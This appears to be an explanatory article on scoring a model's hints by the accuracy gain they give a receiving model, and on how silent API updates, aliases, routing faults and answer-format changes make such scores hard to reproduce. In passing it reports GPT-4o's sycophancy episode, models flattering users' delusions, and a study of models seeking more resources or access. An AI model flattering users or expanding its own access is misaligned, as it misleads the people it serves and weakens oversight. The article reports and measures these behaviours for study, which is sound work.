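# Reproducibility of usefulness scores when the receiving model is a changing API

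## How one model's output is scored by another model's gain

One way to measure how useful a language model's output is to give it to a second model and record how much the second model's performance improves. Suppose one model writes a hint for each of 100 mathematics problems. If a second model solves 50 of the problems without the hints and 65 with them, the hints score 15 points.

The model that writes the hints is the sender, and the model that reads them is the receiver. Baseline accuracy is the share of tasks the receiver gets right without the sender's output, here 50%. Aided accuracy is the share it gets right with that output, here 65%. The usefulness score is the gain:

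gain = aided accuracy − baseline accuracy = 65% − 50% = 15 percentage points

Papers also report gains as relative improvements, so the unit needs checking. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write advice for larger ones. On a set of tax calculations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 67.2% right alone and 85.6% with the advice. The paper's abstract reports this 18.4-point gain as 27.4%, which is 18.4 divided by the baseline of 67.2. A gain is also a net figure, so the hints in the example may have rescued 15 problems and spoiled none, or rescued 20 and spoiled 5. Only the repair rate (how many of its failures the receiver now gets right) and the harm rate (how many of its successes it now gets wrong) distinguish these cases.

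Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) applied the procedure to four senders and seven receivers in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*. Each receiver first answered benchmark questions alone. Each sender wrote one piece of step-by-step reasoning per question, with no information about which model would read it, and all seven receivers were given the question with that text unchanged. Any difference in results between two receivers given the same sender's reasoning therefore comes from the receivers.

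Other studies let the sender see more. In the tax experiment, Asawa and colleagues showed the advisor the receiver's first attempt, and the receiver then revised its answer using the advice. Such advice responds to one receiver's particular mistakes, so a stored copy is poorly suited to testing a different receiver later. A hint written without seeing the receiver's attempt does not have this drawback.

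### What a sender can send

The output scored is most often a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models increasingly long opening portions of traces from 12 reasoning models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The output can also be advice, which the sender writes for one case at a time, as in the tax experiment, or a summary, whose usefulness depends on what the receiver can still do with the shortened text. Aggarwal and colleagues say their method would apply to summaries, plans and critiques without modification.

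Developers often call written instructions for a type of task a "skill." *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) treats a skill's gain as varying from task to task. For example, a calculator skill may help with converting a medical quantity between units but not with defining it.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea with a prediction market in place of the receiving model. It has models propose questions whose answers should bear on a larger forecast, such as whether a recession is coming, and scores each question by how far the market price moved around the time its answer became known.

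### Why not ask a judge model for a rating

It would be cheaper to show each hint to a third model and ask for a mark from 1 to 5. The trouble is that a text can look good to a judge and still not help anyone. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this on explanations that models gave for refusing a request, a case where an exact check was available: change precisely the facts that the explanation names, and see whether the request now goes through. Three judge models, asked whether the stated reasons were correct, gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5. Those marks barely separated explanations that worked from ones that did not, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.62. (AUROC is the probability that a working explanation gets a higher mark than a failing one, counting ties as half; 0.5 is chance.)

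In the same study, when the judges were asked instead whether acting on the explanation would succeed, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92, and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. A strong judge asked the right question can therefore replace the measurement, at least where the outcome follows from stated rules. However, the exact check was needed to determine which of the three judges were strong enough.

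Other work supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores of open-source reward models (models trained to rate responses) did not track how much a trace helped weaker models reach correct answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) studied judges whose feedback is used to train or steer other models. It found that finer-grained ratings often improved the training but did not consistently make the judgments more accurate.

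The problem of changing models also affects judges. *CARE-MH* (2026), a re-examination of mental-health benchmarks, replaced deprecated evaluator models with newer ones and had the new ones score the same responses. It reports how the evaluations changed on the MentalChat16K benchmark. On a second benchmark, CounselBench, most results differed from the originals by less than 0.05.

A weakness of scoring by gain is that it rewards giving the answer away. A hint that reads "the answer is 5" will raise the receiver's accuracy more than an explanation will. Unless a study checks for this, its scores may mainly reflect leaked answers. Roytburg and colleagues checked by counting only the portions of each trace that came before the correct answer first appeared. The new ranking of senders agreed fairly well with the original (rank correlations from 0.61 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order), so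 their score did not mainly measure leaked answers.

### How an experimenter reaches the receiver

Anyone with the hardware can download, store and run the parameters of an open-weight model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, also require the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. An experimenter who keeps a copy of all this can return to the same version later.

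A hosted model runs on a provider's servers. The experimenter sends a text and a model name through an API, the provider's interface for programs, and gets a text back. That name is the experimenter's only information about which model answered.

An alias is a name that the provider may point at successive versions of a model. For example, OpenAI updated the model behind `chat-latest` on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026, and promises more updates, according to its *Changelog*. A study that used this alias in July and again in late October would have reached two different receivers. A snapshot is a name, often containing a date, that the provider says refers to one fixed version. On its *GPT-5.6 Sol* model page, OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model" so that behavior stays consistent.

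Aliases and snapshot names are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two. It promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a snapshot name, but this promise does not cover the serving software around the model, and each name has its own retirement schedule.

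Even a receiver that never changes can solve a problem on one call and miss it on the next, because a language model usually picks each next word or word fragment by a weighted random draw. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warn that output can still vary when the temperature, the parameter that controls how widely the draw ranges, is set to zero.

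### Three meanings of "reproducible"

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result reproducible if a different team gets it with the same measuring system, and replicable if a different team gets it with a different one. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) adopts these definitions but acknowledges that repeating a study on a commercial model fits neither, partly because the model may have changed in between. This difficulty applies directly to usefulness scores because the receiving model is a central part of the measuring system. It helps to replace the ACM's two categories with three separate questions.

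Recomputing a usefulness score from stored responses requires the receiver's answers, with and without the hints, and the rules for grading them. No model has to be called again unless a model did the grading. Even so, the same stored responses can produce different scores, as Sarkar (2026) found when he audited his own study in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* He had ranked eight open models by how consistently they extract the structure of a prompt, and some prompts had been measured in more than one round. Two equally defensible rules for merging the rounds gave different figures for four of the eight models and moved the study's headline number by about 7 points, with no new model calls. A usefulness score depends on similar choices, such as whether an answer in the wrong format counts as a failure.

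A score can be rerun on the same receiver only while that model remains available, and even then random variation can change the result. Sarkar sent identical requests repeatedly, with caching switched off so that the service could not return an earlier reply. He compared the returned lists of prompt components by dividing the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. The average overlap ranged from 0.39 for the least consistent model to 0.96 for the most consistent. These figures measure agreement between lists of labels, not problem-solving accuracy, so they do not show how much a gain would vary between runs. Averaging over many tasks should reduce that variation.

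Ten weeks after the measurements, four of Sarkar's eight models had disappeared from the commercial service he used. The models were open, but he reached them through someone else's servers, so for a rerun they count as hosted models. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated an earlier study of how models use feedback to fix programs. During that work, Anthropic deprecated one of the two models involved, the snapshot `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`, and the team ran every experiment that needed it before the cutoff date. Anyone who repeats the work after the model's removal will have to choose a substitute, which changes the question the study answers.

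Changing the receiver can change the scores without changing the conclusion. If sender A's hints beat sender B's by 15 points to 10 on one receiver and by 6 to 4 on another, both results support the conclusion that A writes the better hints. Experiments that cross many senders with many receivers have produced different estimates of how often conclusions hold in this way. A claim about size ("these hints are worth 15 points") is harder to reproduce on another receiver than a claim about order ("A's hints are better than B's"), so readers need to know which kind of claim a study makes.

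### Whose score it is

Written out in full, the gain has four arguments:

G(s, r, T, d) = aided accuracy(s, r, T, d) − baseline accuracy(r, T, d)

where s is the sender, r the receiver, T the set of tasks and d the date of the run. For a receiver kept unchanged on the experimenter's own machine the date adds nothing but random variation. For a hosted one it can decide which model, or which version of the serving software, produced the answers. The sender does not appear in the second term at all. Half of the subtraction describes the receiver alone, and if a provider replaces the receiver with a model that already solves most of the problems, the score of the old hints can fall although nobody has touched them.

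Published results seldom include all four labels. Roytburg and colleagues write their main measure as a function of the sender only, although the formula behind it averages over two receivers, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and their results table ranks the 12 senders from first to last. The shorthand does little harm here because they tried further receivers and name the ones they used, and both main receivers are open-weight models that other laboratories can download. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that usefulness comes from the pairing of sender and receiver and is not a property of the text alone, which the sender-only notation hides. When the receiver is a hosted model behind an alias, readers may be unable to recover the missing labels, because the name given in the paper may now refer to a different model.

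## Why a change in the receiver changes the score

Three quantities fix the gain: the baseline accuracy b, the repair rate r and the harm rate h. When the receiver reads the hints, it still solves a share 1 − h of the tasks it could do alone, and it now solves a share r of the tasks it could not. Therefore

aided accuracy = b(1 − h) + (1 − b)r

and subtracting b gives

gain = (1 − b)r − bh

The first term is the share of all tasks that the hints rescue, and the second is the share that they spoil. Reitich (2026) gives the same identity in *Correction and Corruption*, calling the two terms "correction" and "corruption". The identity follows from counting, so it holds exactly for any set of tasks graded both with and without the hints.

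### A better receiver, the same hints

Suppose a provider replaces the receiver with one that can solve more of the tasks alone. The hints and both rates stay the same, with r = 0.50 and h = 0.05.

| Baseline accuracy | Rescued (points) | Spoiled (points) | Aided accuracy | Gain (points) | Gain ÷ headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 2 | 68% | 28 | 47% |
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 86% | 6 | 30% |
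| 95% | 2.5 | 4.75 | about 93% | about −2 | −45% |

The gain falls by r + h, here 0.55 points, for every point that the baseline rises. It reaches zero at b = r/(r + h), or about 91%, and above that level the hints lower accuracy overall. Aided accuracy rises with each row of the table, so the finished system improves even as the usefulness score of the hints falls.

Reitich writes the break-even condition as r > h × b/(1 − b), where r is the repair rate, h is the harm rate and b is the baseline accuracy. The repair rate has to be more than three times the harm rate at a baseline of 75%, and more than 19 times at 95%. If the harm rate at a 95% baseline is above 1/19, or about 5%, hints would lower accuracy overall even if they repaired every failure.

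Actual benchmarks often run into these limits. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents on 87 tasks with and without written skills. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalysed public runs from that benchmark, grouping them by agent and task. In 823 of the 1,421 groups, the agent never succeeded without the skill, so the skill could not lower its success rate. In another 259, the agent always succeeded without the skill, so the skill could not help. The batch of runs with stronger models had a higher average baseline (31.7% against 26.7%) and a smaller gain (17.0 points against 22.0). The formula predicts this direction, although the benchmark's maintainers also selected the runs differently for the two batches.

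A gain near zero is especially hard to interpret because the receiver may no longer need the help, or may fail with and without it. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 49 software-engineering skills in which 39 produced no gain. With or without the skill, the agent passed every task in 24 of those cases and had the same imperfect pass rate in the other 15. Publishing the baseline next to the gain distinguishes these situations. Wang and colleagues prove that no score can do so if it is zero whenever accuracy is the same with and without help.

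Even then, r and h remain unknown because the gain is a net figure. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 arithmetic problems, reducing the number correct from 191 to 183. It may have changed anywhere from eight to 17 correct answers to wrong ones, and only a record of each answer before and after revision can show how many.

### Dividing by headroom

The usual repair is to divide the gain by the headroom, 1 − b. Physics teachers have long done this to compare classes that start from different levels, and Li and colleagues report it for every agent under the name normalized gain. In terms of the three quantities it is

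gain ÷ headroom = r − h × b/(1 − b)

If h is zero, the baseline drops out and the result is the repair rate. If h is above zero, the second term grows quickly as b approaches 1. This is why the last column of the table falls from 28/60 (47%) to 6/20 (30%) even though neither rate changes.

Education researchers have raised the same objection. PhysPort's *Normalized gain* guide cites a finding that the measure "implicitly assumes that losses are zero" when losses are fairly common. That research could not determine whether students had lost any understanding or had only guessed right the first time. The same problem arises with models, because a study that makes one attempt per condition will count a chance failure on the aided run as harm. Dellwo (2010) proposed splitting normalized gain into a gain and a loss and judging a course by both, which amounts to reporting the two terms of the formula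 separately.

The error can run in either direction. In the table, dividing by headroom penalises the stronger receiver. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) found the opposite bias in physics classes, where the normalized figure favoured groups with higher starting scores. By the formula, that can happen only if the stronger groups correct more of their errors or lose fewer correct answers.

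*SkillsBench* tested Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in the same agent software. From 4.7 to 4.8, the baseline rose from 42.1% to 45.7%, while the gain fell from 11.1 points to 8.4 and the normalized gain fell from 19.1% to 15.5%. The higher baseline could explain both drops only if the skills made Opus fail about a third of the tasks it solves alone. It seems more likely that r or h also changed, or that chance contributed, since each figure is based on three runs per task.

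### Why the repair rate moves as well

Holding r fixed was a convenience. The tasks that a better receiver still fails are mostly the harder ones among those the old receiver failed.

Suppose the old receiver fails 60 of 100 problems without hints and solves 30 of those with them. The new receiver solves 40 of the 60 without hints. Those 40 are probably the easier problems, which are likely to be the ones where a hint used to be enough. The hints will therefore probably fix fewer of the remaining 20 than the half expected if those 20 were a random draw. In the extreme case, all 20 come from the 30 that the hints never fixed. The repair rate is then zero, and with h still at 0.05 the gain is −4 points instead of the 6 in the table.

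However, a better receiver may also get more out of the same hint. The results of Aggarwal and colleagues contain both effects. Llama-3.1-70B failed 529 of 833 arithmetic questions alone, and reasoning from the senders repaired 99% of those failures. It failed only 31 of 757 multiple-choice science questions, and 45% of those failures were repaired. Gemma2-2B, a far smaller model, failed 233 of the same science questions, and 60% of those failures were repaired. But Phi4-14B failed only 22, fewer than Llama, and 69% of those were repaired, so the difficulty of the questions a receiver fails alone cannot fully explain the repair rate.

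The harm rate depends on the receiver too. Reitich had two models exchange worked solutions to the same 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it read Mistral's solutions, with a repair rate of 0.40 and a harm rate of 0.27. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it read Llama's, with a repair rate of 0.80 and a harm rate of 0.06. With Mistral's baseline but Llama's repair and harm rates, the 16-point loss would have become a gain of about 16 points. The actual gain was 51 points, so the change in rates mattered at least as much as the change in baseline. Because the sender changed along with the receiver, the comparison doesn't show which of them changed the rates.

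### Routes from an update to the score

An update to the receiving model can change the score in several ways. The table below shows how each kind of update would affect the measurement, and the next section covers what providers disclose about their updates.

| What changes in the receiver | Effect on the baseline | Effect on the response to hints | Visible without the hints? |
|---|---|---|---|
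| Knowledge or ability | Rises | r shifts, because harder failures remain | Yes |
| Readiness to follow supplied text | None | r and h change | No |
| Answer format | Recorded baseline falls | Recorded r rises if the hints show the right format | Yes, as an apparent loss of ability |
| Refusals | Falls if the task alone triggers them | r falls and h rises if the hint triggers them | Only in the first case |
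| Reasoning by default | Usually rises | Supplied reasoning becomes partly redundant | Yes |

**Following supplied text.** Two versions of a model can differ in how much they trust text supplied to them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports how often models adopted a proposed answer, presented, for example, as a calculator's output. On word problems, Llama-3.3-70B adopted the proposed answer in 25,322 of 77,242 trials. Its same-size predecessor, Llama-3.1-70B, did so in 34,564. In a separate arithmetic test, the newer model was also more likely to reject tool outputs whose last digit was wrong, while the older one mostly accepted them. Such a change lowers h when hints are wrong and may lower r when they are right. The models were given bare answers, and a receiver may treat a full explanation differently.

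A fall in the harm rate is therefore not necessarily an improvement. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) points out, about a related measure, that a model that responds weakly to every correction causes little harm but also discards what is useful in them. It helps to look at the failures that the hints do not repair, which *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) divides into neglect, where the solver repeats its wrong answer, and failed attempts, where it changes to another wrong answer. If neglect rises after an update, the receiver has probably begun to ignore the hints. More failed attempts would suggest that the remaining tasks are harder or that the receiver uses the hints less well.

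**Answer format.** Most studies grade answers with a parser, a small program that extracts the answer from the receiver's text. Suppose the receiver answers 80% of questions correctly without hints and 86% with them. After an update, it starts to wrap its answers in a sentence, and the parser rejects a quarter of the correct unaided ones, so the recorded baseline drops to 60%. If the hints end with an answer in the expected format and the receiver copies it, aided accuracy stays at 86%, and the measured gain rises from 6 points to 26 even though the hints haven't improved.

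In the study by Aggarwal and colleagues, the receiver Gemma3-12B got 50 of the 757 science questions right alone, although random guessing among four options would give about 189. With the senders' reasoning, it repaired 95% of its failures. Answers that the parser could not read would produce this pattern, but this is a guess because Aggarwal and colleagues do not explain the figure.

Zhang and Long documented a similar effect in how *SkillsBench* grades its tasks. In three tasks, the grader applied a rule that appeared in the skill but not in the task. One required a distance between map locations to within 0.01 km, which the agent could match only by using a map projection named in the skill. The average gain was 74.6 points on these three tasks, compared with 18.7 over the whole set. Some of the gain on the three tasks was ordinary help, since the skills also taught the procedure. Zhang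 and Long did not rerun the agents with the rules stated in the task.

If the receiver starts refusing tasks, the effect on the score depends on what triggers the refusals. Suppose the same receiver, which scores 80% alone and 86% with hints, begins to refuse a tenth of the tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. If it refuses them with or without the hint, the accuracies fall to 72% and 77.4%, and the gain drops only slightly, from 6 points to 5.4. If it refuses them only without the hint, because the hint supplies reassuring context, the gain rises to 14 points. If it refuses them only with the hint, perhaps because the hint resembles text planted to manipulate the model, the gain becomes −2.6 points.

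A receiver that starts to reason by default before answering will produce for itself much of what a reasoning trace used to supply. Its baseline rises, and the problems it still fails are those where step-by-step work was not enough. Aggarwal and colleagues leave the size of this effect open, since their seven receivers were all general-purpose models. They name a reasoning-trained receiver as the obvious untested case.

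A laboratory could watch for changes cheaply by rerunning the tasks every week without the hints. This check would miss a change in how readily the receiver follows supplied text, as well as refusals that only the hints trigger. It could also miss two changes that offset each other, such as an improvement in the receiver's knowledge and an answer format that the parser rejects.

Rerunning only the aided condition is worse. If the stored baseline of 40% came from the old receiver and the new one scores 86% with the hints, subtracting gives a gain of 46 points, but the actual gain is 28 points on the old receiver and 6 on the new. The surrounding text also has to match. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a study of how advice leads models to abandon correct answers, found that earlier text in a conversation can change the error rate before any advice is given. It therefore measured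 each effect against a control with the same earlier text and no advice.

### When the gain is also the training signal

A sender can learn from the receiver's results. It writes advice, the receiver attempts the task, and the training procedure uses the outcome to determine which advice to make more likely. If the receiver changes partway through training, so does the reward.

With a fixed receiver, the same advice is ideal whether the reward is the gain or the aided accuracy, because the advice cannot change the baseline. An update to the receiver disturbs the reward in two ways. First, it shifts the reward's overall level. In the example at the start of this section, the average reward for unchanged advice would immediately drop from 28 points to 6. A training method that compares each result with a running average of past rewards would then treat most new advice as bad until the average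 caught up. Comparing several pieces of advice for the same task, all tested on the receiver at the same time, avoids this problem.

A change in the receiver also changes which advice earns the reward. If the new receiver always solves a task alone, advice cannot help and may do harm, so the sender does best by writing something harmless. *AdviSD* (2026), on training models to advise others, analyses a simple case in which the choice of advice affects success in some situations but not in others. Failures in situations where the choice makes no difference give weaker support to the better advice. The paper also analyses how each training step changes the advice, and therefore the failures that later steps can learn from. A new receiver would change those failures too, even if the sender stayed the same.

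Wang and colleagues list two methods that train the receiving model and withdraw a skill during training, one when the skill's gain falls below zero and the other when the gain is no longer positive. With the rates in the example, the gain reaches zero at a baseline of about 91%, even if the skill repairs the same share of failures as before. Training is meant to change the receiver, so a falling gain can be a sign that it has absorbed the skill. When a provider changes the receiver, the same fall doesn't show whether training has worked.

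The final score comes from the updated receiver, but the sender learned to give much of its advice while training with the old one. A low score could therefore mean that training failed or that the advice suits the old receiver better than the new one. Comparing copies of the sender saved before and after the update can distinguish these explanations only if every copy is scored with the same receiver.

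## What changes behind the name of a hosted model

A hosted receiver can keep the same name while the provider changes the numerical precision of its weights, any instructions added to each request, the screening of requests and answers, the choice of server, or the software that turns the model's probabilities into text. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into those affecting the model, the system around it, and the surface through which people use it, such as a chatbot or an API.

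| Layer | What it does | How a change could reach a usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model has learned | Baseline, repair rate and harm rate can all move |
| Numerical precision | Sets how exactly the servers calculate | Close choices between words can go the other way |
| System prompt | Adds the provider's instructions to the user's text | Answer format, length and trust in hints can shift |
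| Safety classifiers | Screen requests and answers | Some tasks or hints meet a refusal |
| Routing | Picks the model or server for each request | Some answers come from a different receiver |
| Serving software | Picks words from the model's probabilities | Faults and new settings change the text |

Behavioral drift is a change over time in how a model served under one name responds to the same inputs. A silent update is a change affecting a hosted model's behavior that the provider has not publicly tied to a version and date. Announced updates can also cause drift, and a silent update can occur without any change to the weights, for example when a provider tightens a safety classifier without announcing it.

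A setting in one layer can also hide a change in another. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and tested how often they declined chances to expand their own resources or access. A copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice declined 1.2 points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice when both reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. Kaplan measured dispositions, not problem-solving, but a receiver could similarly behave as before after an update to its weights, then change visibly when the provider shortens its default reasoning.

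### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023

In the best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models that OpenAI has long since superseded. The eight tasks included mathematics, sensitive questions, programming and a medical exam. They sent each version the same prompts, used the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation.

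In one task, the prompt asked the models to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what guessing would give, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average response shrank from 638 characters to about four. The June version of GPT-4 answered without showing any steps, and almost always said the number was composite.

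Chen and colleagues also asked the questions without the step-by-step instruction, so their data contain a usefulness score for that instruction. They did the same for a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits gives 1. Each cell below shows the accuracy without the instruction, the accuracy with it, and the gain in points.

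| Task and receiver | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, GPT-4 | 59.6% → 84.0% (+24.4) | 51.0% → 51.1% (+0.1) |
| Primes, GPT-3.5 | 50.5% → 49.6% (−0.9) | 60.4% → 76.2% (+15.8) |
| Happy numbers, GPT-4 | 27.0% → 83.6% (+56.6) | 32.0% → 35.2% (+3.2) |
| Happy numbers, GPT-3.5 | 32.2% → 30.6% (−1.6) | 27.6% → 48.2% (+20.6) |

In March, the instruction to think step by step helped GPT-4 a great deal and GPT-3.5 not at all. By June the pattern had reversed. GPT-4's headroom on the prime task grew from 40.4 to 49.0 points, so a lack of headroom cannot explain its lost gain. On the happy numbers task, its baseline rose by 5 points while the gain fell by more than 53. A laboratory that reran only the questions without the instruction would have recorded a modest improvement and missed the drop in the gain. However, the instruction contains no information about the particular problem,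 so a receiving model that ignores it might still use a hint.

The first version of the paper, released in July 2023, reported a much larger fall in accuracy on the prime task, from 97.6% to 2.4%. It had tested only prime numbers, and a model that calls every number composite gets all of those wrong. In the later data, the June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" for 488 of the 500 primes, an accuracy of 2.4%, and for 499 of the 500 composites. Adding the composites to the test raised its overall accuracy to about half without any change in the model.

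In response to the first version, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that readers were mistaking changed behavior for lost capability. Capability is what a model can do when prompted suitably, and behavior is what it does with a particular prompt. A test of only primes cannot distinguish a model that can recognize primes from one that tends to answer "prime".

The balanced test answers part of this objection. The March version's 84.0% is well above guessing, and when Chen and colleagues read its working on eight numbers, they found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. But the test does not show that the June version had lost the ability, since another prompt might have brought the working back. The drop in a usefulness score is real either way, because the score depends on what the receiver does with the text it gets. The distinction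 still affects the remedy, because a new prompt can help only if the model still has the ability.

In the programming test, whether GPT-4 improved or declined between its March and June versions depended on the grading method. Chen and colleagues first sent the models' unedited answers to 50 easy problems to an online judge, which runs the code against tests. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the code from running. With everything but the code removed, the March version still passed 52% and the June version passed 70%.

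Format also affected a test in which the models answered questions by searching Wikipedia through a software agent. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the agent could not parse the March version's replies, even correct ones. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, including some that went from wrong to right. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June.

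27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so random variation accounts for only part of the 27%.

Chen and colleagues found the fall in GPT-4's programming score by comparing two separate versions that OpenAI offered side by side. Their results show what can happen to a study that requests the model by the general name "GPT-4" when that name moves to a new version, but not that either version changed after its release. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) incorrectly describes the fall as occurring without any version change.

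*ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT month by month. On a reading comprehension test, its score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. On an emotion recognition test, its score rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July and was back at 25.10% in September. The largest changes came between March and April and between June and July, which fits occasional new versions better than gradual change, though users could not confirm this from the name "ChatGPT".

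### Updates under an unchanged name

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI attributed the change to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and rolled it back within four days (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout. A more agreeable receiver might accept wrong hints more readily, which would raise the harm rate, and a team that repeated the experiment a week later would be testing a different version. The account concerns ChatGPT, so the dated API snapshots of GPT-4o may not have changed.

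The model behind an alias can also change its behavior drastically without an incident of this kind. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how OpenAI's models respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations that began from 14 prompts. For the comparison over time, GPT-5 graded the replies for helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and harmful behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

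The prompts came from SpiralBench, a public benchmark that had been run on the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest` in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same alias in early October. Harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior by about ten to one in August, but the ratio had roughly reversed by October.

The team made the same comparison for `chatgpt-4o-latest` and found roughly equal results in both months. This makes it less likely that a change in the simulated user or the grader caused the reversal, because such a change would probably have affected both models' results. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, though, and the August run was not part of the team's own experiment. Kaplan notes that neither this study nor that of Chen and colleagues reports the smallest change it could have detected. That omission matters less for a tenfold reversal than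 for a shift of a few points.

OpenAI offers this alias to let developers test the model used in ChatGPT, so the model behind the alias is supposed to change when ChatGPT's does. Researchers can't tell from the name when it has changed. The study did not measure usefulness, but a receiver's willingness to disagree is likely to affect it when some of the hints are wrong.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared each API alias with the version of the model on ChatGPT's website. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed more on the website, but the difference was smaller. A usefulness score measured through the API may therefore not hold for the chatbot of the same name, even on the same day.

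### Faults and routing

A hosted model's answers can change even when its weights don't. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made some Claude responses worse in August and September 2025.

One was a routing error in Anthropic's system that, from August 5, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the responses worse. A routine load-balancing change then worsened the problem, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's request went to a wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

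An incorrect setting on some of Anthropic's servers caused another fault. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. The fault lasted from August 25 to 28 for Opus 4 and 4.1, and from August 25 to September 2 for Sonnet 4.

The remaining fault involved numerical precision. To choose the next word, the servers compare the probabilities of many candidates. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which candidate was most likely, and the best one was sometimes dropped. When Anthropic rewrote this code, it removed an earlier workaround and exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely candidates. The bug depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it, so the same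 prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

If a routing fault sends 16% of requests to the wrong servers, and the receiver's accuracy is 20 points lower there, overall accuracy falls by 3.2 points. A study that measured the baseline before the fault and the aided accuracy during it would then record a gain of 11.8 points when the true gain was 15. Alternating aided and unaided requests would spread the loss across both. Sticky routing makes the error harder to predict, because one experimenter may see no misrouted requests and another may see far more than 16%.

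Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began. As part of the repair, Anthropic replaced the approximate shortcut with an exact method and warned that this could slightly alter which unlikely words the model considers. A rerun after the repair therefore may not exactly match a run from before the faults.

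An outsider with a few prompts can learn very little about unannounced changes to a hosted model. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, and they suspected a silent infrastructure change. They ran each of their 25 prompts three to five times, so random variation could equally explain a single new failure.

Providers also deliberately send some requests to another model. Kirgis and colleagues report that ChatGPT routes particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and that researchers cannot test this automatically at scale. Abraham and Bucknall found that no provider in their sample disclosed in its API responses how it routed the request.

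Such a fallback can produce a gain or a loss even when the hints themselves are useless. Suppose the main model solves 80% of tasks, the fallback model solves 60%, and the hints help neither model. If a word in the hints sends a representative tenth of the tasks to the fallback model, aided accuracy drops to 78% and the hints score −2 points. If the fallback model is the stronger one, useless hints appear to help. If the same tasks go to the fallback model with or without the hints, the score is the average of the two models' gains, weighted by how many tasks each receives.

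### What a backend identifier reveals

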